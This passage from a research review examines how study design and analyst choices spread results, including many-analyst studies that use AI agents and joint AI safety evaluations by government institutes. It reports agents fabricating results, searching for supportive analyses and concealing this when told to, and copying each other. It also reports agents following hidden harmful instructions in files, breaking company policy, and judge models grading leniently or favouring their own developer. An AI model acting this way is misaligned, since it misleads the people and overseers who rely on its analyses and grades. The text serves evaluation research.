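On average, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse. In the standardized analysis, seven designs showed a significant negative effect at the 5% level, two showed a significant positive effect, and the other 36 showed no significant effect. If the true effects are normally distributed across designs with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.169, about three designs in ten would show an improvement even with unlimited participants.

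The Q statistic tests whether the designs' results differ by more than chance. To calculate it, researchers divide each estimate's distance from the average by that estimate's standard error, square the result and add up the squares. If all 45 designs had the same true effect, Q would be around 44, one less than the number of designs. In the standardized analysis, Q was 161.5, which is 3.7 times as large. H is the square root of that ratio, 1.92.

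Running every team's data through the same analysis reduced Q by only 11% and τ² by about a sixth, so the teams' analytic choices added little variation. But the teams had few choices to make, such as whether to exclude some participants, because the organisers required every main analysis to be an ordinary regression comparing the two conditions. The small reduction in Q therefore doesn't contradict the many-analyst studies, in which teams had far more freedom.

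Random allocation also gives less protection when participants drop out, and about 8% quit partway through. The dropout rate differed significantly between the two conditions in four designs, about twice as many as expected by chance. Effects in those four designs were on average 0.26 more negative than in the others. Accounting for this lowers τ from 0.169 to 0.153 and shrinks the average effect to −0.066, so uneven dropout may explain some, but not most, of the variation.

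Holzmeister and colleagues found no other projects that isolated design heterogeneity in this way. Across 11 estimates of design heterogeneity, the median H was 3.36, compared with 1.08 for differences between populations. H exaggerates the contrast, because it rises with sample size and Landy and colleagues' designs had several times as many participants as a typical Many Labs site. In Cohen's d, the median τ was 0.23 for designs, still nearly four times the 0.06 for populations. But ten of the 11 design estimates come from Landy and colleagues' five hypotheses, each counted twice, so nobody knows how typical these figures are.

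### One thing or several?

Two sound designs that repeatedly give statistically significant results in opposite directions can't be measuring the same quantity. For hypothesis 1, at least, the teams were estimating different things, such as willingness to admit to a bias and relative warmth towards different groups.

The evidence on competition is less clear. Huber and colleagues sorted the 45 designs by the moral behaviour they measured: cheating or deception in 23, donations to charity in nine, generosity to other participants in nine and something else in four. They also recorded whether winning paid money and whether the moral choice affected who won. Together, these features explained only 6.4% of the variation between designs in the standardized analysis, so the differences can't be explained simply by, for example, competition increasing cheating but leaving generosity unchanged.

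The features may still be important. Forty-five designs are too few to detect most differences between types, and a feature may matter only in combination with others, as with the choices in the immigration study's simulation.

Part of the spread may also come from the conversion to Cohen's d. If competition reduces donations by £0.05 in two designs, but donations have a standard deviation of £0.10 in one and £0.25 in the other, d is −0.5 in the first and −0.2 in the second. The conversion can make effects look more different than they are, but it can't turn a negative effect into a positive one.

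Poor designs don't seem to be the main cause of the variation. In the competition study, each team rated ten other designs for how informative they were, and the ratings weren't clearly related to the effects. The evidence of variation was weaker, but still present, among the better-rated half. Landy and colleagues removed 18 designs that outside scientists had rated below 5 out of 10, and their conclusions hardly changed. No team consistently got larger effects than the others.

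Landy and colleagues asked 141 outside scientists to predict each design's result from its materials, and the scientists' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual effects. The scientists could also tell, to a lesser degree, which designs for the same hypothesis would give larger effects. But like the finance teams, they seem to have expected much less variation than there was. Their average forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the designs, compared with 0.56 for the results.

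More precise hypotheses might make study designs more alike. Landy and colleagues suggest that researchers spell out the underlying theory before designing a test. But their results show that a specific hypothesis isn't enough. Hypothesis 2 specifies both a behaviour and a reaction to it, yet it had the highest τ of the five. It also had the largest average effect, and larger effects varied more in the Many Labs projects too.

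Huber and colleagues defend their broad question by arguing that researchers already draw broad conclusions from single designs. In a well-known experiment, Falk and Szech tested whether people would give up money to save a mouse's life, and compared individual decisions with decisions in a market. Their research question, whether market interaction erodes moral values, was much broader than the choice they studied. Researchers who make a claim that general have to allow for the variation between designs, while those who make a claim only about cheating in puzzle contests do not. The same distinction between broad and narrow claims applies when evaluators choose their own tasks for testing an AI model.

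### What the average represents

Holzmeister and colleagues define the "meta-effect" as the average effect over all the populations, designs and analyses that could test a hypothesis. They see no reason for researchers to care more about one design than about the full range of equally justifiable ones.

But nobody can list that range. Volunteers devised the 45 competition designs under the organisers' rules, which required short online experiments between strangers. About half measured cheating. Different rules or volunteers could have produced a different mix of designs, and possibly a different average. The average also doesn't correspond to any particular situation. A manager who wonders whether a sales contest will lead staff to inflate their figures would learn more from the designs in which lying helps people win.

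For anyone who does want the average, adding designs is more useful than adding participants. If K designs each have sampling variance σ² and the variance between designs is τ², then

standard error of the average = √((σ² + τ²) / K)

The competition designs had a typical sampling error (σ) of 0.108, and the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.169. A single design therefore has a total uncertainty of 0.20, while the average of all 45 designs has a standard error of 0.03. If Huber and colleagues had put all 18,123 people into one design, its sampling error would have been about 0.015, but its result would still typically have missed the average over designs by about 0.17.

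This also limits what a single-design study can detect. Even with unlimited participants, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect only if that effect were at least 0.47, more than five times the one Huber and colleagues found. (Their article gives 0.302, but that figure matches the sampling error of 0.108, not the variation between designs.)

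## AI agents as the analysts

Studies with human teams are slow and expensive. The finance experiment took about 27 person-years. Organisers also can't assign researchers a political view or a type of training, so they can only compare people who already differ in many ways. In 2026, several groups ran many-analyst studies with AI agents instead. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, run it, read the output and try again. Gao and Xiao ran an experiment modelled on the finance study in about 25 hours, for $1,558 in model fees. Researchers can also give two groups of agents the same data, question and model, and change only one paragraph of the instructions, so any systematic difference in the results comes from that paragraph.

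Identical instructions produce different answers because a language model picks each word partly at random. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) used six models in 480 attempts to analyse how often the Canadian province of New Brunswick reappoints people to public posts. The estimates varied even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because the models sorted records and handled missing values differently. Most runs nevertheless found, as a human analyst did, that the reappointment rate had no significant relationship with the number of appointments.

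### Telling agents what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how far instructions can move a conclusion. They used the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a US election survey. The survey question was whether people who watch more TV news have policy positions that better match their declared ideology. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family, and each agent received one of five "personas":

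- **Negative:** the hypothesis is probably false.
- **Standard:** neutral instructions.
- **Positive:** assume that the hypothesis is true, but keep to sound practice.
- **Confirmation-seeking:** search exhaustively for the defensible analysis that best supports the hypothesis.
- **Strong confirmation-seeking:** do the same by any means, and don't mention it in the report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited every run by reading the full transcript, including the code. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The others had faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. In pilot runs, some agents had recited the published red-card findings from memory instead of analysing the file.

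Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the TV news question ranged from negative to positive. Agents judged a hypothesis supported more often under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for the programming trial, with the red-card data in between. The gap was largest for the programming trial, which was randomised, although human reanalysts had less room to disagree when the data were experimental.

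Most of the gap came from telling agents to search for support. The negative and positive personas, which differ only in the stated belief, gave fairly similar results. The auditor rejected more than half the runs under each confirmation-seeking persona, compared with 21–23% under the other three. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

One weakness of the audit is that the auditor, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models. Its analyses had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have been the most capable of the four, but a model may also grade work that resembles its own too favourably.

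### When a stated belief is enough

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a different result. Its agents also received a paragraph stating a belief, but they were all told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to look for support. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported different, and often opposite, results on each of four questions, which covered immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

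The likely reason is that these agents had more room to search. Each one fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew from round to round and widened again when the agents chose what to report. One agent with an anti-immigration persona took a negative association as evidence for its view. An agent with the opposite persona attributed a similar association to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to try so many alternatives. The two experiments also used different models and measured different outcomes, so a direct test would have to vary only the amount of searching.

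On the immigration data, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. Miao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.028 between pro- and anti-immigration human researchers and conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of it. The human gap is an unreliable benchmark because the evidence that politics shifted the human teams' estimates is weak. The evidence that beliefs shifted the agents' estimates is stronger because Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs. They also shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes, and the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.008.

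The reviewers did not catch the problem. An AI reviewer from another company found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training found no major error in 31 (78%). But the reviewers read summaries of the analyses without the code, and they often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.30 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Passing this review is only modest evidence that an analysis was sound.

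### One hundred and fifty agents and six market trends

Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the trading records of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how six features of the market had changed each year from 2015 to 2024. They did not try to steer the agents. The questions resembled those in the human finance experiment, but only the one on market efficiency was identical. One hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in isolation, because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's output.

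The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after written comments from two AI reviewers, and revised again after reading the five top-rated reports. The table combines figures from this study and its fuller first account, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). The medians and shares of variance are from the first stage.

| Yearly change in | Median (%) | Interquartile range, working alone | After AI review | After the top reports | Most influential choice (share of variance) |
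|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Signed or absolute values (17%) |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or plain values (88%) |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or plain values (21%) |
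| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Definition of impact (62%) |

The first-stage interquartile ranges were between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error. In the human finance experiment, the same ratio ran from about 0.8 to 2.7. The two studies used different data, but the comparison gives no reason to expect agents to agree more closely than people do.

Trading volume shows how one choice can produce nearly all the variance. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5%. The two groups had different estimands, and both answers are correct because the fund's price rose. Within each group, the interquartile range was 0.25 or less. In the immigration study, by contrast, recorded choices explained almost none of the variation between human teams. But for three of the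 agents' six questions, the most influential choice explained about a fifth of the variance or less.

Agents built on the same model also tended to choose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price movement helps to predict the next. All the Opus agents compared the variance of price movements over short and long periods. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions.

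### Review without agreement, and agreement by imitation

AI review hardly changed the spread of the agents' estimates. In response to it, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but estimates moved away from the median about as often as towards it. The randomised test of peer review among economists likewise found no consistent effect on the spread.

The top reports reduced the spread for three questions, left it unchanged for one and increased it for two. Gao and Xiao's headline figure, a fall of 80–99%, applies only where agents converged on one measure.

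Much of the convergence looks like copying. Four of the five top reports used the same definition of price impact, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. For trading volume, two top reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The interquartile range stayed the same, although 91% of the agents had changed their measure. Such a swap doesn't change the interquartile range as long as more than a quarter of the agents still use each measure.

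Copying can also move the whole group to a new answer. When estimating the trend in volatility, 1% of agents treated 2020 and 2022 as exceptional years before reading the top reports, and 96% did afterwards. The estimated trend fell from about 3% a year to 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether the agent used logarithms. Setting those years aside may be reasonable, but nearly every agent took the idea from the same few reports. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates are more alike but no more correct.

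### Fewer paths than human teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared AI with people more closely by using the same data and instructions as the human finance experiment. The data were confidential, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote code from a description of the files, and the researchers ran it on their own computers. They collected 158 sets of results.

| Yearly change in | Human median (%) | AI median (%) | Human interquartile range | AI interquartile range |
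|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realized spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Realized spread on client orders | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Market orders' share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI results were markedly less spread out than the human results. By the interquartile range, that is true for only three of the six questions. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which reflects more of the unusual estimates, was narrower for the AI on every question except market orders' share. On that question, one of the simplest, a tenth of the AI runs reported growth of 120% a year or more. Those runs must be wrong, because a share can't more than double every year from 2002 to 2018 unless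 it starts extremely close to zero.

The AI runs used fewer of the available methods than the human teams did. They almost never worked with daily figures and rarely removed outliers, whereas many human teams did both. Similarly, all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line and none averaged percentage changes, although most of the human finance teams had. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Averaging percentage changes was a major source of outliers among the human teams, so a narrower range of methods is sometimes an improvement.

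It becomes a problem when researchers use agents' results as a standard for judging people's. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that could have been run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 agent analyses of the immigration data, all of which had passed review, and calculated an m-value for each human result. If the human results were typical of that collection, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. But the human results would also look extreme if the agents had tried too narrow a range of methods, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried. The human teams also had little reason to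 report selectively, because they were guaranteed co-authorship.

### Choices that a checklist misses

Researchers usually compare analyses by sorting the choices in them into a list of categories. Bertran and colleagues did this for the red-card data, but a third of the 1,120 choices they extracted from one model's runs fitted none of their categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds its categories from the code instead. Its program uses language models to split each script into separate decisions, then groups decisions that have the same effect under different names. It treats alternatives that one analyst could not sensibly combine in a single script as options for the same choice.

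They applied the program to 204 of those agent analyses and to scripts from 19 of the original human teams. It found 317 choices with 777 options, most of which appeared in only a few analyses. The program recovered at least 91% of the decision points in Bertran and colleagues' curated list, but 60% of the most common decision points it found were missing from that list. The reports accompanying the scripts omitted about 7–9% of the decisions, though that rate roughly doubled when a different model read the scripts.

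A choice matters little if nearly everyone makes it the same way, so Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

The effective number of options is 2 when two options each appear in half the analyses, and 1.1 when they split 95% to 5%. Seventeen choices appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses and had an effective number above 1.5. The exact total of 317 is less meaningful, because repeated runs on identical input gave totals from 281 to 317.

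Even this detailed record didn't predict the results well. A regression on 36 of the choices explained 29% of the variation in whether new analyses would support the hypothesis, and 8% of the variation in their odds ratios. Like the regression in the immigration study, it mostly added up separate effects. Miao and colleagues examined their own immigration analyses with a method that allows for combinations of choices. Given the recorded choices behind one positive and one negative result, the method identified which was which 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because analyses by the same agent resemble one another and the method may have been trained on near-copies of those it was tested on. Still, it supports the view that much of the human teams' unexplained variation came from combinations of visible choices rather than hidden ones.

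### Agreement between copies of one model

Analysts that run on the same model can agree closely without being right. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, at least 80% of the runs estimated the yearly change in clients' share of volume at −3.7%, while the middle half of the human estimates lay between −3.5% and −2.4%. Nobody knows the true figure, and Huang and colleagues take no position on which side is correct. The agreement among the runs can't settle the question, because it may only reflect GPT-5.2's strong tendency to use one method.

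Changing the model can replace one consensus with another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 measured trading volume in shares, which implies a decline. Among the Opus agents, 80% measured it in dollars, which implies growth. A researcher who used only one of these models would see broad agreement on the trend's direction and might not notice that the question was ambiguous.

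Running the same model more often doesn't solve this. Suppose that the typical estimates of different models vary with standard deviation M, and that repeated runs of one model vary with standard deviation R. With n runs from each of k models,

standard error of the average = √((M² + R²/n) / k)

If M and R are both 1, increasing the runs of one model from ten to a hundred lowers the standard error only from 1.05 to 1.00. Splitting the hundred runs evenly among ten models lowers it to 0.33. That figure is right only if the models' preferences are independent, and it leaves out any mistakes that all the models share, as models that learned from much of the same text probably do.

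In later work, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the analysis choices available for a published paper and another reject the indefensible ones, rather than running many agents to see which methods they picked. Further agents ran the remaining combinations and checked the code. Gao and Xiao applied this procedure to ten papers, then had a model from a second company repeat it. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the second model never proposed adjusting for a trend, an adjustment the first had made in every analysis. As a result, 46% of the second model's analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% of the first's. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, though this would still miss any choice that none of them proposes.

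## Several organizations testing the same AI model

An organization that evaluates an AI model chooses tasks and instructions, as the designers of the competition experiments did, and decides how to grade the answers, much as analysts decide how to treat a dataset. Both kinds of choices caused disagreement in the earlier studies. No published study appears to have given many fully independent teams the same frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and the same question. The closest evidence comes from joint tests by government institutes and from studies that grade the same output in more than one way.

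### Three institutes and one model

In late 2024, government AI safety institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. This was a pilot for a new network of such institutes. Technical staff met weekly, recorded their choices and compared results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores on two public benchmarks:

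| Institute | GSM8K (school maths problems), accuracy | SQuAD2.0 (reading questions), F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points lower. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way the software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the mistakes in its first test had come from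 the test setup rather than the model.

A gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and the US. The ± figures are about one standard error for benchmarks of this length, so the gap would be two standard errors if the institutes had used separate questions. They used the same questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The gap may be due to the UK apparently using different worked examples.

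The reading benchmark includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark, and the US spent extra time refining its own. The US F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. The institutes had different estimands, so neither made a mistake. The UK measured what the model does when someone simply asks, while the US measured what it can do after an expert has refined the prompt. An evaluator worried about misuse may care more about the US figure, since a determined user would refine prompts too.

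### Translation and grading

The February 2025 exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models with 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the network was then called, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

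Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this division of work from the published reports in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Japan also ran independent tests, as did Australia in Mandarin, but most of the other institutes translated prompts or graded answers in their own languages. The ten sets of results are therefore better evidence of differences between languages and graders than of how much ten separate evaluations would differ.

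Another AI model, called a judge model, graded the answers, and people checked its grades. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest for Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). An institute that relied on the judge alone could easily have mistaken differences in the judge's accuracy between languages for differences in the models' safety.

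Grading became harder in July 2025, when the institutes tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to do harm, some had a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent had to read, and others were benign but easy to handle unsafely. A larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller one in 14% to 35%.

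These differences between languages have several possible causes. Each institute graded between one and three languages, and some graders forced every case into pass or fail while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The institutes also had to translate parts of the software tools, which broke some of them. On the leak tasks, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded Farsi suspected this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in that language, not because it was more cautious. It also saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, which often left harmful tasks half finished.

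The exercise's two judge models disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were more lenient than the human graders for most languages. In some cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. The human graders failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

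### Which settings mattered

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, then each changed different settings. The table lists the main changes. A token is a short piece of text, and temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Change | Effect |
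|---|---|
| Harder puzzles (Cybench instead of Intercode) | Success fell from 67.5% to 10.5% for Model E and from 56.5% to 8.2% for Model F |
| Extra instructions to reason step by step | On Intercode, success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% for E and from 56.5% to 55.6% for F |
| Temperature of 1.15 instead of 0.55 | On Intercode, E's average score fell by about 39%, while F was much less sensitive |
| Limit of 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no additional successes |
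| No Python tool | Success fell slightly, but on Intercode E used 13 times as many tokens and F 120 times as many |

In a statistical model of all the runs, only the choice of puzzles and, for Model E, the temperature had clear effects. (The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary name Model F instead, apparently by mistake.) Model F ran with two additional settings that restrict the choice of words, which may have reduced the effect of temperature. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 but test with different amounts of randomness.

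The weak effects of prompts and tools can be reconciled with the pilot, in which small differences moved scores a lot. The institutes tried only two alternative prompts, and the uncertainty around each result was wide. The agents also found ways around the missing tools, for example by starting Python from the command line. More importantly, the institutes changed one setting at a time within a common set-up, so a fault like the one in Singapore's maths test would have affected every run and gone unnoticed.

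The institutes found some faults of that kind when they read the transcripts. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file that the test machine couldn't download, although the file opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Many of these puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so the faults didn't necessarily cause the failures.

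Organisations that summarise repeated attempts differently can report very different scores from the same runs. Each model tried every puzzle ten times. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. An evaluator who counts a puzzle as solved after at least one success would report a score 57 percentage points higher than one who requires all ten attempts to succeed. For Model E, the difference would be 49 points. Readers who want to know whether an attacker could eventually succeed need the higher score, while those who want a dependable assistant need the lower one.

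### Who designed and ran the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded the role of every member institute in each of the three exercises. There were ten members, and the US did not take part in the last exercise, so this gives 29 records:

| Exercise | Led and ran tests | Ran tests without leading | Contributed without running tests | Role not documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
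| February 2025 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Institutes ran models in 13 of the 29 records, and only Singapore and the UK did so in all three exercises. In six records, an institute that wasn't leading designed something new, such as tasks, metrics or a variation on the main test. For example, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 agent tests. Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. The reports mention no runs by Kenya.

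Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with power, and argue that a country can contribute to an evaluation without gaining the ability to carry one out. Their records also matter for measuring disagreement, because institutes that share tasks, software and a grading guide will tend to agree and will share any mistakes in those materials. Several of the 13 records describe variations on the lead institute's test, so an institute that ran a model was not necessarily replicating that test.

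The coding relies on published reports, which may cover the leaders in more detail than the other participants. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so the seven undocumented roles could range from a comment at a meeting to substantial work. The reports also can't show whether an institute that ran no models lacked the means or preferred to specialise, and Canada, a rich country, is among those with no documented runs.

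### Singapore and South Korea build the same test separately

A bilateral test comes closer to a replication. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes each built their own software for the same 12 scenarios in 2026. In one scenario, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the agent's own company is considering suing the other company, so a safe agent leaves that out of the email to outsiders.

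The institutes used the same three agent models, ten runs per scenario, the same judge model and the same grading criteria. They built the rest separately. For example, Singapore used local or imitation versions of the agents' tools, while Korea connected some tools to live services. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run and connected the agent to a simulated user in different ways. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

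| Scenarios from | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six gaps are smaller than 5 percentage points, well within what chance would produce with about 60 runs on each side. The sixth, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, is 23 points. If the runs were independent, chance would produce at least one gap that large among six comparisons about 5% of the time.

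The two institutes agreed that Model B was safe on those scenarios. It met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. They differed on whether it completed the tasks correctly. The gap on individual correctness criteria was modest, with Model B meeting 91.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's. But a run counts as fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so a few more missed criteria can turn many runs into failures. The brain-imaging teams' yes-or-no answers likewise differed more than their maps did.

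Another gap comes partly from how the institutes treated unfinished runs. On the Korean scenarios, Model C met about 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74% in Korea's. But Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that hit the length limit, while none of Korea's runs hit it. Counting those eight runs as meeting no criteria would lower Singapore's figure to 79% and close about two-thirds of the gap. This is the harshest way to count them, since an unfinished run may have met some criteria.

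Safety scores have a similar problem, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion as "not applicable" when the agent didn't reach the relevant step. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, 2.1% of the criteria were not applicable in Singapore's runs, compared with 12.8% in Korea's. Korea's software therefore gave the model fewer opportunities to fail, and a comparison of safety percentages alone would not show this.

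The institutes also agreed on how the models ranked for safety, but not for competence. Model B met the largest share of the applicable safety criteria in both institutes' runs of both sets of scenarios. On the Korean scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A met the most in Korea's.

People rechecked about a tenth of the runs by hand. They agreed with the judge model on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's, far more than in the 2025 exercise. Baek and colleagues had replaced broad questions, such as whether an email contained "sensitive information", with narrow factual ones, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). The narrower questions probably raised agreement, but the models and tasks had changed too. The measure is also more forgiving because it counts criteria rather than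 whole runs. In Singapore's sample, human and judge differed on 3 of 408 criteria but fully agreed on 91.7% of the runs.

The remaining disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge model graded this as safe because the agent revealed no secrets. The human grader marked it as not applicable because the agent had never seen them. Both institutes used the same criteria and judges in this test. If each had set its own, such differences in interpretation could have affected their published results.

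### One set of transcripts, several graders

Researchers can isolate the effect of grading by giving the same transcripts to different graders. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this with 2,160 episodes in which an AI agent handled a request from a simulated airline or shop customer. The benchmark scores an episode by comparing the agent's actions and the final state of the company's database with a correct answer prepared in advance. A company serving real customers has no prepared answers, so it may ask a judge model to read the conversation instead. Im's judge read every episode twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

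| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 96% of the episodes and the benchmark passed 53%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the benchmark failed. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed this episode, but the benchmark failed it because the database should not have changed.

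High repeatability hid this disagreement because the same judge is lenient each time. Repeating a judgment can reveal only the errors that vary between readings, just as extra runs of one model can't reveal the preferences built into it. The 98.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that ignored the transcripts and passed episodes at random, at the same high rate, would agree with itself about 90% of the time. It would agree with the benchmark about 53% of the time, so the observed 56.2% is barely better than chance.

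Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes by hand without seeing any automatic verdict, then weighted the sample to represent all the episodes. The benchmark agreed with their labels about whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 82% of cases, and the judge did in 58%. Most of the judge's errors were undeserved passes. In about 11% of all episodes, the benchmark failed the agent when the labellers thought it had handled the task correctly. Before discussing their differences, the two labellers agreed with each other about task correctness in 84% of episodes, but about whether the agent had followed company policy in only 65%.

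The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model and an old one by 2026, so some of its leniency may reflect limited ability. The humans found 11 episodes in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The main judge passed all 11, even when it had the policy document. The strongest judge that Im tried passed 6 of them without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A better model with more information made different mistakes, but it still could not replace the benchmark's scoring.

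Newer judge models also differ from one another. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether four AI models would notice. Four judge models, one from each company whose model was tested, graded the same 200 answers. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a sample of 50 answers, the judges each rated between 66% and 84% as appropriately cautious, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% that way.

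The judges also tended to favour models from their own company, after allowing for each judge's overall leniency. The effect was large enough to change which model seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer. With only four companies, the evidence is modest (p = 0.04). Still, a developer that grades its own model with its own judge could get a more favourable result than an outside evaluator, even if both grade the same answers.

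### Two readings of one risk report

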